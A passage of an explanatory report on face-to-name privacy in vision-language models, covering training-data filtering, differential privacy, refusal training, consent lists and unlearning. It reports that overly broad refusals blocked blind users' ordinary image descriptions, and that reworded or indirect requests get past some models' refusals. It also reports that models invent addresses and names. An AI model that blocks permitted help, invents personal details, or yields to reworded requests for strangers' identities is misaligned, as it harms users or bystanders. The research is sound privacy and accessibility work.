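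CommonPool's face detector missed some clear faces. When CommonPool's makers tested it, it found a face in 90.53% of the images that contained one. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector over 100,000 random images and checked by hand those where only the second detector had found a face. They confirmed 854 images with human faces that the original detector had missed entirely, which implies 100 to 119 million such images in the full dataset. Most of these faces were tiny, at under 400 square pixels, but some were of high quality. A name appeared in the caption or the image in 52 of the 854 cases. At that rate, CommonPool would contain about 6.7 million images with an unblurred face and a name, though not always the name of the person shown.

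Training one model twice, with and without face blurring, and then trying to extract names from tight crops of faces would settle whether blurring stops a model from learning names. DataComp trained such pairs of models but compared their general accuracy rather than testing whether names could be extracted. Its models trained on blurred faces could still guess people's race and gender better than chance, but the paper could not determine whether this was because the blurring missed some faces or because the rest of the picture contained clues.

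Blurring probably protects Tansley better than it protects a film star. If the detector catches the face in her one photo, the model can learn only to associate her name with grey hair, a cup and a bowling green, and little of that will be visible when she is on a train. A star has thousands of photos, so the detector will miss some of the faces, and the model could also learn to associate the star's name with a haircut that recurs in many of the others. Blurring does not protect Tansley, however, if the detector misses her face.

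A stricter option is to drop every image in which a detector finds a face. *Multimodal C4* (2023) did this for one release of its dataset. A manual check still found six plausibly identifiable faces, including a passer-by in the background of a street photo, but the paper judged the remaining rate low. A model trained only on images without detected faces would presumably be worse at describing people.

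### Removing names from captions

Developers can instead keep the faces in the training data and remove the names. The small models from Hintersdorf and colleagues offer some evidence that this works. No caption in the training data named the 100 control actors, and the test almost never matched those actors to their names. But these actors also appeared least often in the images, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model is trained on many images of a face without a name.

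Looser links between names and faces in the training data also seem to help. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022) describes a model trained on videos, where a person's name appeared only if somebody said it and the automatic subtitles picked it up. The model was much worse than CLIP at choosing the right celebrity from 120 names, a test on which CLIP got 86% right. Its developers suggest that it may therefore pose less of a privacy risk than models trained on captioned web images.

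Finding all the names is difficult. Hong and colleagues ran software that detects personal information over 12.8 million CommonPool samples. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text inside 3.3 million images, though many of its detections were false alarms. Cleaning only the captions would leave names that appear in images, such as on a conference badge or in a screenshot of a profile page, where a VLM can learn to read them.

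Captions can also identify a person without naming them. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that a model might still learn a private individual's occupation, place of residence or social media username. If the school captions a photo "our secretary at the summer fair", a name filter will leave the caption unchanged, and the model may connect Tansley's face with her job. A filter that removes every name also stops the model from learning to recognise a president, so sparing public figures requires a list of who they are.

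Another approach is recaptioning, in which a model writes new captions to replace the ones from the web. A generated caption would normally leave out Tansley's name, because the captioning model has no access to it. Alper and colleagues mention unconfirmed speculation that the developers of Flux, a family of image generators that draws celebrities poorly, used recaptioning or deleted names.

Developers publish little about what they filter. Hong and colleagues note that companies often don't disclose their training data, so it is unclear whether any popular commercial model used CommonPool. One of the few named examples of filtering is SigLIP, an image–text model like CLIP, which Webster and Furon list among releases that advertised removing personally identifiable information. In tests by Rubab and colleagues, SigLIP still correctly named 47.0% of celebrities from a list of 500 names, compared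 with 88.7% for CLIP and 70.1% for a similar model called MetaCLIP. The filtering may have contributed to the lower score, but SigLIP also differs from the other two in its training data and loss function.

### Differentially private training

Filters have to find personal data before they can remove it. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting how much a model can learn from any one training example. Suppose $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that are identical except that one includes Tansley's captioned photo. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $O$ of possible trained models,

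$$P[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, adding her photo hardly changes which model training is likely to produce, so nobody can learn much about the photo by studying the model. The usual method computes a gradient for each example, which is the adjustment that example would make to the weights. It shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed size, adds the gradients together and then adds random noise to hide the contribution of any single example.

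This method is hard to apply to CLIP because CLIP's loss compares each image with all the other captions in the batch, so no example has its own loss. *Safeguarding Data in Multimodal AI* (2023) describes an early private version of CLIP, whose accuracy fell as the privacy setting became stricter. In *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training a model to write captions, since each caption has its own loss. They used 233 million web images with the faces already blurred, in batches of 1.3 million, and set $\varepsilon$ to 8.

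Private training reduced accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. On ImageNet, without any further training, the private model classified 7.8% of images correctly, compared with 25.2% for the same model trained without privacy. With $\varepsilon$ set to 1, accuracy fell to 1.1%. But on a test of whether a model can tell a correctly ordered caption from a scrambled one, the private model scored 86.6% and the ordinary one 87.0%. The method seems to preserve patterns that recur across millions of examples and to lose finer distinctions, such as one woman's name.

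The formal guarantee at these settings is weak. With $\varepsilon$ at 8, one photo could in the worst case make some outcome about 3,000 times more likely (a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$). Real attacks usually achieve much less than this, and Sander and colleagues cite evidence that even models with $\varepsilon$ at 100 can resist them. They tested classification and captioning but did not try to extract names.

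The guarantee also applies to each image–caption pair, not each person. Someone with ten photos in the data has an effective $\varepsilon$ of up to 80, which guarantees practically nothing. This suits the purpose quite well, because Tansley, with one photo, gets full protection while a film star with thousands gets none, and no one needs a list of public figures. But a private individual whose photo has spread across many websites also loses protection, unless the developer first removes the duplicates, as Sander and colleagues did.

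Developers would have to apply differential privacy at every stage of training. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a one-billion-parameter text model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its developers warn that applying the method only during fine-tuning leaves the original training data exposed and can create a false sense of security. Most VLMs start from pretrained parts, so using differential privacy only in the final stage would not remove a name that one of those parts had already learned.

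## How reliably do models refuse to name people?

Filtering and blurring miss some photos and captions, so a finished VLM may still link a few private people's faces to their names. Developers therefore also train models to decline when a user asks who is in a photo. If the model refuses every time, the man on the train would not learn Moira Tansley's name from it.

### How developers make a model refuse

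One method is to fine-tune the model on examples of refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, includes an example. It pairs a photo of a person and the question "What is this person's personality type?" with the response "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." Training on such examples adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{photo}, \text{question}).$$

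Suppose one example pairs an image of Tansley with the question "Who is this?" The loss becomes small once the model is very likely to decline, even if it still links her face to her name, because the loss depends only on the probability of the refusal.

Developers can also reward the model for declining to name people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several of the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. If they prefer polite refusals over answers that name a stranger, the model will refuse more often. But the reward depends only on what the model writes, so this training can also leave the stored association between face and name in place.

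Other safeguards do not change the model's weights. A system instruction is text that the developer places before the user's messages, such as a rule never to identify anyone from their face. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs. For GPT-4V, OpenAI ran text recognition software on uploaded images and scored the extracted text to catch harmful requests hidden in pictures. A filter could also look for names in the model's answers, but it would have trouble telling a stranger's name from the name of a shop or an author.

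None of these measures deletes a stored association, which is why Webster and Furon could still get names out of GPT-4o. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a system instruction or filters, which leaves only the refusals it learned in training.

### OpenAI's tests and rules

In 2023, before the public release of GPT-4's image features, OpenAI policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal said the model could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, the company was holding back face analysis partly because some jurisdictions require consent to use biometric data.

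When GPT-4V came out that September, OpenAI had made it refuse to identify anyone, famous or not. It also refused to say whether two photos showed the same person, to state someone's age or race, or to guess things the picture gave no basis for, such as a woman's job.

OpenAI tested the refusals on photos of celebrities and members of Congress, and used photos of employees to represent semi-private and private people. The model refused more than 98% of the time, and its accuracy at identifying people fell to 0%. OpenAI describes its accuracy tests as offering five answers, so random guessing would have scored about 20%. A score of 0% therefore means the model was declining to choose, and does not measure whose faces it could recognise.

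OpenAI published a single refusal rate for everyone, so the rate for private people may be higher or lower than the rate for celebrities. At a failure rate of 2%, a model would fail to refuse 20,000 of every million requests, although the failures in these tests evidently didn't produce correct names.

Later models refused less reliably to compare two photos. GPT-4o declined to judge only about 6% of the difficult pairs that Sony and colleagues showed it.

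OpenAI's general rules for how its models should behave, the *Model Spec* (October 2025), forbid a model from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. Neither developers nor users can override this. What counts as private depends partly on the context: a model should provide the phone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number. By that standard, Tansley's name is harmless on the bowls club's website but presumably private when a stranger on a train asks for it.

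The same edition allows models to work on sensitive material that the user supplies. For example, a model may turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, as long as it adds no sensitive information of its own. If the man uploads the club's captioned photo along with his own, he has supplied Tansley's name. But the model would still be adding that she is the woman on the train, so this exception probably shouldn't cover his request.

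OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow these rules. In October 2026, it reorganised the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

Developers disagree about whether models should name public figures. In July 2025, GPT-4.1 refused to name Barack Obama from a campaign photo, and Claude Sonnet 4 described the setting instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL all named him. Mistral's model misidentified Priscilla Chan, pictured with her husband, Mark Zuckerberg, as his former colleague Sheryl Sandberg, who does not resemble her.

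None of the six models named a man who was not well known, although the photo had been his social media profile picture for years. Gemini, Llama and Qwen answered that the photo showed nobody notable. Mistral's model answered that it couldn't identify people in images, but it had named Obama. A model's explanation for not naming someone is therefore poor evidence of what it can do.

### Refusing and not knowing

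A model that doesn't name Tansley may be protecting her privacy, or it may be unable to identify her. In *PII-VisBench*, Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues (2026) tested how models treat people with different amounts of online presence, using photos of 200 people in four groups of 50: globally known figures, people with a moderate presence such as academics and regional celebrities, real people for whom a reverse image search found little or nothing, and invented people whose faces came from an image generator. For each photo, they asked for 20 pieces of personal information, including name, age, home address and passport number.

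Shahariar and colleagues put these 4,000 questions to 18 open models. On average, the models refused 60.6% of the questions about the best-known people, 69.0% of those about the least-known real people and 66.4% of those about invented people. The share of non-refused answers that contained personal information (the "disclosure rate") fell from 9.10% for the best-known people to 5.34% for the least-known.

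Models differ widely, which the averages don't show. All figures in the table are percentages, and "little-known" means the real people with almost no online presence.

| Model | Refused, best-known | Refused, little-known | Disclosure rate, best-known | Disclosure rate, little-known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 95.1 | 97.1 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.7 | 87.4 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
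| Qwen3 8B | 61.3 | 80.0 | 6.63 | 2.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.7 | 58.6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.0 | 55.6 | 21.00 | 4.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.3 | 32.7 | 26.13 | 26.40 |

Some of the published disclosure rates don't fit their definition, which is the share of answers, excluding refusals, that contain personal information. The judging model that measured disclosure counted 98.5% of InternVL3-14B's responses about little-known people as refusals, which leaves about 15 answers per 1,000 questions. A single disclosure in one of the three test runs would have produced an average rate of about 2%, but the published rate is 0.23%. The researchers probably calculated the rates over all questions, including refused ones. If so, the share of answers containing personal information was higher than the published rates, and for LLaVA-1.5-7B it would be nearly half for little-known people.

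A "disclosure" could also be false, because the judging model looked for personal information without checking whether it was correct. The disclosure rate for invented people was 6.46%, and any details specific to them, such as an address, must have been made up. The rate for little-known real people was lower, at 5.34%, so most of those disclosures probably also came from guesses or visible traits. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-13B supplied a street address for an invented person, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro refused. A made-up address wouldn't reveal where Tansley lives, but it could send someone to the wrong home.

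The models refused 76.31% of requests to name little-known people but only 47.02% of requests to name the best-known people. This difference may reflect greater protection for private individuals, or the models may simply not recognise them. One of the three methods for detecting refusals searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I am unable", which a model might also use when it doesn't recognise a face. If Tansley is protected only because a model doesn't recognise her, she loses that protection as soon as it learns her face from a new photo.

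Earlier research found a different pattern for questions asked in text. Shahariar and colleagues cite PrivQA, a benchmark that gives a text model explicit rules about what it may reveal. In that benchmark, models protected lesser-known people less well. The two results are compatible if models are worse at applying privacy rules to obscure people but also have less information about them.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on how refusals are counted. For questions about the best-known people, GPT-4.1-mini classified 27.6% of Qwen2.5 7B's responses as refusals, while another judging model, Qwen3Guard, classified 82.4% as refusals. The table averages the rates from these two judges and the phrase search. The researchers also limited each response to 20 tokens, or around 15 words, so they would have missed any personal information that came after a long introduction.

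Newer and larger models did not always refuse more often. Refusals rose with each generation of Qwen, but fell from about 92% in InternVL3-8B to about 81% in its successor. Averaged over the four groups, Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter version refused about 71% of questions and its 32-billion-parameter version about 58%. The researchers suggest that newer InternVL models may refuse less often because their developers were trying to reduce unnecessary refusals.

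Shahariar and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 reword the questions. Models that had often refused mostly kept refusing, but refusal rates fell by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points in some models, particularly the small SmolVLM ones. Indirect requests can also get around refusals, even in models that decline a plain question.

### What descriptions reveal

A model may refuse a direct question and then answer it in a description. *Safe-LLaVA* (Kim, Sirnam and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 refused to state a person's race or gender but would mention their body type when describing a picture. Body type alone doesn't identify anyone, but if the man on the train is working from a staff list, a description of a slim woman of about sixty with blue eyes could rule out most of Tansley's colleagues.

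Kim and colleagues built PRISM, a benchmark of 2,200 images that tests whether models reveal a person's age, gender, race, eye colour or body weight. They asked models about each trait directly, then asked them to describe the image and checked whether any of the five traits appeared. InternVL3-8B refused 63.03% of the direct questions, but only 26.65% of its descriptions avoided all five traits. Many of its apparent refusals were only statements that the trait was hard to determine from the image.

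Most of the other open models hardly ever refused. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 2.87% of the direct questions but more than half of the questions in PII-VisBench. The two benchmarks ask about different things, which probably explains much of the gap. In PII-VisBench, models on average refused 90.13% of requests for a US Social Security number but only 13.73% of questions about gender, which a model would normally mention in a caption.

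To test whether training could stop both kinds of disclosure, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite LLaVA's training data. GPT-4o replaced answers to direct questions about the five traits with refusals and removed mentions of the traits elsewhere, for example by changing "woman" to "person". The original data mentioned gender more than 400,000 times. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rewritten data and compared it with one trained the same way on the original data.

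| Training data | Direct questions refused | Refused when told not to refuse | Descriptions without any of the traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA data | 9.61% | 7.09% | 6.30% |
| Rewritten data | 98.52% | 96.27% | 91.64% |

The rewritten data did not lower the model's scores on general image benchmarks. Refusals can be much more consistent when the training data also covers descriptions, at least for a short list of traits. But the model still mentioned a trait in about one description in twelve, and when told not to refuse, it answered almost one in five questions about eye colour.

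This kind of training makes a model less useful to blind people who want to know what someone looks like, and it doesn't necessarily make the person harder to identify. PRISM tests only the five traits, so a model could get a perfect score and still name Moira Tansley from her photo.

### System instructions

A developer can add a system instruction in minutes, and it is much cheaper than retraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a single instruction protected personal data in images in *VisualLeakBench*. They tested written data such as phone numbers and passwords, not faces, so their results give only indirect evidence about naming people.

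The researchers generated 500 images of sticky notes, each with one piece of made-up personal data. They asked four models to read the notes, posing as a user who said the information was their own. They then repeated the test with a system instruction to protect personal data, and ran both versions on about 25 real images, such as emails, forms and chat messages. The table shows how often each model wrote out the data in full.

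| Model | Notes, no instruction | Notes, with instruction | Real images, no instruction | Real images, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.4% | 2.2% | 44.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 20.4% | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |

The instruction worked well for three of the models but made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash's rate on the synthetic notes. Gemini did follow it on the real images and when the researchers supplied the notes' contents as plain text. Wang and colleagues conclude that something about the look of the synthetic notes made the instruction fail. But Gemini's rates with and without the instruction were identical to the decimal, which an error in that one run could also explain. The zeros for real images come from so few images that the true rate could still be as high as 13%.

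Without the instruction, 331 of Claude's 372 failures were answers that gave the data first and a warning afterwards. A grader that looked for cautious language first would have put its failure rate at about 28% instead of 74.4%. On a smaller set of 96 images, changing the user's stated reason for asking moved Claude's rate by 48 percentage points, while Grok-4's stayed at 18.8%.

Some of these answers arguably aren't leaks. The user already had the note, and OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed models to transcribe sensitive material that a user supplies. Someone who can't read their own handwriting has a good reason to ask. However, a model can't tell whether the note belongs to the user, just as it can't tell whether the man on the train already knows Tansley.

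The models also protected some kinds of data much better than others. GPT-5.2 wrote out 85.7% of phone numbers and every date of birth, but only 1.4% of Social Security numbers and 2.0% of credit card numbers. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to refuse particular formats without learning a general idea of privacy. If so, a lanyard that reads "M. Tansley, School Office" would get little protection, because its format doesn't mark it as sensitive.

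## Who counts as private, and who is harmed by refusal?

A model that names presidents but not school secretaries has to tell them apart, which is unnecessary if it refuses to name anyone. A face alone does not show who has a public role. A film star and her identical twin, for example, look almost the same, but only one is a public figure. The model must therefore recognise a face before it can determine whether to name the person.

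A model could refuse to name Moira Tansley without recognising her if it recognised only public figures and treated everyone else as private. But it would still have to compare her face with theirs, and if it made a mistake, it would give her someone else's name. To build a model that recognises each private person and then withholds the name, a developer would have to collect private people's faces, which would itself seriously threaten their privacy. A model that could not recognise any faces would protect Tansley most thoroughly, but it also could not name a president from his face.

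### Three ways to draw the line

A developer could design a model to name no one, only public figures on an approved list, or anyone it recognises with confidence. The table compares how these designs treat five people who are hard to classify.

| Person in the photo | Refuse everyone | Approved list | Name anyone recognised with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike of a celebrity | No name | Possibly the celebrity's name | Possibly the celebrity's name |
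| Local official | No name | Named only if the list includes local office | Named if the model learned from enough captioned photos |
| Person briefly in the news | No name | Usually no name | Named if the training data included the coverage |
| Child of a famous parent | No name | No name, unless on the list in their own right | Named if press captions named them often enough |
| Someone who was once famous | No name | Named until somebody removes them from the list | Probably named, because the old photos are still online |

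Refusing to identify anyone protects all five, but it also withholds names that hardly anyone would want to keep private. In 2023, OpenAI listed as an open question whether models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing, who died in 1954.

With an approved list, as with any gallery, the risk to ordinary strangers grows with its length. If a stranger has an independent chance $f$ of wrongly matching each of the $N$ people on it, the chance of at least one wrong match is

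$$1 - (1 - f)^N.$$

For a list of 10,000 people and a false match rate of one in 10,000, this comes to 63%. Lowering it to 1% would require a false match rate of about one in a million, and a look-alike would still be at much greater risk than the average stranger.

Someone also has to decide who belongs on the list. A local councillor is a public figure at a planning meeting, where residents may have good reason to ask who she is, but perhaps not at the supermarket with her children. A list of names would treat her the same way in both places. Listing a politician can also expose a child who isn't on the list, since a description such as "the prime minister with his daughter" may be enough to identify her.

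The main advantage of a list is that people can opt out of it. Google had a celebrity recognition tool that let well-known people do this, and OpenAI was considering the same approach in 2023, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. Opting out would suit someone who was once famous, provided they knew about the list. But a VLM has no gallery from which a developer can delete a face. The developer would have to run a separate face recognition system with its own gallery, or check the names in the VLM's answers against the list, which would fail to protect a private person who shares a name with a celebrity on it.

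If a model may name anyone it recognises with confidence, no one needs to list the people it can name. But its confidence depends on what it has learned about a face and has little to do with whether the person has a public role. A passenger filmed arguing on a plane might appear in more captioned photos within a week than a councillor does in ten years. A model trained on those photos could still name the passenger long after the public had forgotten the argument.

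A model can also misidentify people with high confidence. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI told reporters that its model might invent a name for someone "on the threshold of being famous", or mistake one technology executive for another. Confidence thresholds can fail even with few candidates. In *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind*, Lee, Sato and colleagues (2020) describe smart glasses they built that could name five members of their laboratory. The glasses gave a name only if the system's confidence was at least 0.5 out of 1, and otherwise estimated the person's gender and age. In tests with ten blind users, naming achieved an F-score of 0.772, where 1 would mean no wrong or missed names.

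Of the three designs, the approved list gives developers the most control over who can be named. But it mainly helps users recognise people whose faces are widely known, and blind people have mostly asked for help recognising people they know.

### What blind people have asked for

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *A Face Recognition Application for People with Visual Impairments*, interviewed eight legally blind people about their social lives. All eight thought they had a right to know who was around them, because sighted people always know. They ranked identity as the most useful information, ahead of people's location, appearance and expressions. Without it, they had to wait to hear a familiar voice, phone their friends or call out "Who's here?", which doesn't work well in a library or a noisy restaurant. One woman and her blind husband arranged to meet just inside the door of a shopping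 mall but went in by different entrances. They found each other only when a stranger told her that a blind man was about ten feet away.

They mostly wanted to recognise friends, but some also wanted to recognise celebrities or slightly famous people. One mentioned the president of a charity, whom she might like to meet at an event. An approved list of public figures would probably not include that person, and neither would a list of the user's friends.

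*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) recounts that when Facebook developed automatic image descriptions for blind users, face recognition was among the features participants requested most. Facebook did not add it at the time, out of concern for the privacy of the people in the photos. The paper also argues that, outside collections of photos of family, friends and associates, a name helps a blind user only if the person is a public figure. That seems too strong, because the name of an unfamiliar colleague or a local official can be useful too.

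Not all blind people want to identify everyone. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022) reviews earlier research in which blind users of camera technology worried more about bystanders' privacy than about their own. Some felt uncomfortable even being told a stranger's gender and appearance, which any sighted person could see.

### The Be My Eyes trial

The clearest example of how refusal harms people comes from Be My Eyes, a company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. In March 2023, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people began testing its AI tool, which used GPT-4V to describe their photos. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

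Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, had used the app to tell the shampoo from the conditioner in a hotel bathroom. Deccan Herald reports that he was disappointed when it stopped describing people's faces and began giving notices that it had obscured them for privacy. He felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

In September, the app went from blurring faces to blocking any image that contained one, according to David Redmond, writing for the Irish charity Vision Ireland. It could no longer describe his T-shirt, the boat or the mountains in a photo of him beside a lake. On AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple devices, one person complained that the app still couldn't describe photos of people after an update.

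Be My Eyes responded in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) that it objected to the loss of basic descriptions, and that identification raised separate, more complicated legal questions. The company argued that without descriptions of faces, blind people had trouble checking their own appearance and enjoying family photos or social media. It also warned that the app might sometimes refuse to process an image at all while the two companies looked for a solution.

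Redmond said the descriptions came back the next morning. He didn't dismiss the privacy concerns, because the app had once given him someone's name without his asking. He compared the dispute to a taxi driver's objection to a guide dog. Society has decided that the passenger's need comes first in that case, but hasn't yet decided whether a blind person's need for a description outweighs a stranger's objection to having their face analysed.

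OpenAI then chose to let the app describe people without naming them. It said it hoped to find a way for blind people to identify others as sighted people do, and called its refusals "fairly broad but imperfect". The trial shows that a safeguard against naming strangers can also block descriptions of a user's own photos, but it gives no measure of how often this happened.

### Albums, archives and newsrooms

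Sighted people have reasons to identify people in photos too. Someone who inherits a family album may want to know which of the children is their grandmother. An archivist with a box of photos from a 1950s bowls club would mostly want to name private individuals, so an approved list of public figures would help little. A few labelled photos from the same club would help more, because the model could compare faces.

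A picture editor who checks whether a photo shows the minister named in its caption is doing verification, and could use an official portrait as the reference. Naming an unknown man in a photo of a riot is identification. A mistake could ruin an innocent person's life, so it seems reasonable to require stronger evidence than a face match before publishing a name. A journalist might have a good reason to ask the model for a name, but someone planning to harass a protester could make an identical request.

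### Letting users keep a list of people they know

A system could name only people who have agreed to let a particular user recognise them, instead of deciding who is public. Zhao and colleagues, some of whom worked at Facebook, tested a version of this. Their Accessibility Bot named someone only if that person was the user's Facebook friend and had allowed Facebook to suggest their name in photos. It labelled everyone else "unknown person". To improve accuracy, it considered only the user's 200 closest friends.

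Six people with visual impairments tried the bot for a week, and four found it helpful. One thought that limiting it to friends would probably solve the privacy problem. Another wanted it to recognise people she saw regularly who weren't her Facebook friends. OrCam, a camera that attaches to glasses, and Microsoft's Seeing AI app let users do this by photographing and labelling their friends.

Passers-by also seem to accept being named to people they know. Lee and colleagues analysed 180 responses to their online survey of sighted people in the US. More than 85% said they would be fine with a blind person's camera naming them if they knew the user. If they didn't, more than half objected and just over 30% were comfortable with it. The respondents tended to like technology, so objections may be more common in the general public.

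Meta has been considering face recognition for its smart glasses, and its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, has made a similar case for identifying people the user already knows. According to *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026), Bosworth said that blind users' top request was to know which of their acquaintances were in the room, and that they were not asking for a central database of faces. He added that veterans with brain injuries wanted help remembering whom they were talking to.

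But the company has reportedly considered going further. MacRumors (2026) describes one option that would name people the user is connected to on a Meta platform, and another that would also name strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram. Under the second option, if Tansley posted pictures of her garden from a public account, a stranger on the train could learn her name. The ACLU of Massachusetts publicised an open letter in which 75 organisations urged Meta to abandon face recognition in its glasses, warning that wearers could name strangers at protests and medical clinics.

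In *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, disability rights advocate Ariana Aboulafia (2026) argues that Meta is using blind people to make an intrusive product more acceptable. She cites a company memo that reportedly proposed introducing face recognition first to people attending a conference for the blind. She also notes that disabled people are disproportionately likely to experience stalking, which face recognition could make easier. These are strong objections to naming strangers, but weaker ones to naming only friends who have agreed to it.

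If users can add people to such a list themselves, the man on the train could label the bowls club's photo of Tansley as a friend. Requiring her to approve the request, as Accessibility Bot effectively did, would prevent this. Even then, the system would have to analyse strangers' faces to check whether they were on the list.

A model as accurate as Qwen2-VL-7B is on LFW would wrongly match a stranger to about two people on a list of even 30 friends, so it would be better for a VLM to pass the photo to a dedicated face recognition system.

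Faces in photos taken by blind people may be harder to match than those in benchmarks. Facebook's algorithm was over 97% accurate on a standard set of photos, but the six people who tried Accessibility Bot estimated its accuracy at 63% on average. They often took dark or blurred pictures, or cut off part of a face. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang et al., 2026) found a similar problem when VLMs identified household products in photos taken by blind people. The best model was right on 98% of good photos and 75% of those with problems such as blur or poor framing.

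A consent list would still work after unlearning removed every name stored in the model. But if the VLM itself matches faces to the list, removing its ability to compare faces would prevent it from using the list, as would GPT-4V's refusal to compare two photos.

### Captions and descriptions

The model doesn't need a list to give a name that is written in or beside a photo. If a blind reader opens the bowls club's web page, the model can read out the caption beneath Tansley's photo, as a sighted reader would. It should attribute the name to the caption, which could be wrong or refer to someone else in a group photo. A lanyard in a photo taken on a train is harder to judge. Reading it aloud gives a blind passenger information that others can already see, but it also answers the man's question.

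When there is no caption, the model can still describe the person, which is often all a user needs, especially when the photo is of themselves. Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, has written about using Be My Eyes as a mirror, according to *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors*. One of the app's testers valued its descriptions of relatives, including some who had died. In both cases, the user already knows who is in the picture.

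Descriptions can cause problems too. One of Lee and colleagues' blind participants was embarrassed after calling a woman "sir" because the glasses had got her gender wrong. A description also can't tell someone entering a meeting which of the six people at the table is their friend. A model that recognized only a list of consenting friends could do that without making Tansley identifiable to the man on the train.

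## How do unlearning and model editing try to remove a person?

Suppose Moira Tansley finds that a model can name her from a photo and asks its developer to remove her. The exact method is to delete her photo and caption from the training data and retrain the model from scratch.

Retraining a full VLM for every request would take too much compute. *SALMUBench* (Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez, 2026) trained a small CLIP model on 400 million image–text pairs, which took about 65 hours on 128 high-end GPUs, or more than 8,000 GPU-hours, and a full VLM takes far more. The developer could save up requests and leave those people out of its next model, but Tansley would have to wait for that model, and anybody who had downloaded the old one could keep using it.

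Another exact method, called SISA, takes less computation. It splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To remove Tansley's photo, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) notes that the developer has to keep every part and every model, which takes a great deal of storage when the models are large.

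Most research is therefore on approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model to try to make it behave like the retrained one. Researchers usually compare the two models' answers. Comparing the models' weights would prove little because training on two completely different datasets can in theory produce nearly identical weights, as Hintersdorf and colleagues note.

### Making the name less likely

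Many methods start from the ordinary training loss. Let $x$ be a photo with a question, $y$ the answer in the training data, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. For a set of examples $D$, the loss is

$$L(\theta; D) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Training lowers this loss, which makes the answers in $D$ more likely. The forget set is $F$ and the retain set is $R$. An example in $F$ might be Tansley's photo with the question "Who is this?" and the answer "Moira Tansley".

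Gradient ascent runs the training backwards on the forget set. It minimises

$$-L(\theta; F),$$

so each update makes her name less likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tried this on a text model that had learned about 200 fictional authors. The model soon became useless and wrote gibberish. The loss has no lower limit: cutting the name's probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers it exactly as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%. The updates therefore continue at full strength long after the name has become unlikely, and they damage weights that other answers depend on. A developer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

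Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$-L(\theta; F) + L(\theta; R).$$

Ma and colleagues tested a version that pairs each forget example with one random retain example. The two terms can push the same weights in opposite directions, which makes the process unstable.

KL minimisation instead tries to preserve the model's previous behaviour on the retain set:

$$-L(\theta; F) + \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

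Here $\theta_0$ denotes the weights before unlearning, and the KL divergence measures how much the old and new answer probabilities differ (zero if they are identical). This keeps the old answers, right or wrong. Both methods still contain the term with no lower limit, so they can also break the model.

Preference optimisation avoids that term. It replaces every answer in the forget set with a refusal such as "I cannot answer that", giving a new set $F_{\text{refusal}}$, and minimises

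$$L(\theta; F_{\text{refusal}}) + L(\theta; R).$$

This is refusal training for a short list of people. Ma and colleagues used a membership inference test and found that the model had not really forgotten them. Also, if the model talks freely about other strangers but refuses to discuss Tansley, the man on the train could guess that she had asked for removal.

### Why negative preference optimisation is more stable

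Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes the name less likely, but its updates weaken as the probability falls. Its loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(x,y)\in F}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

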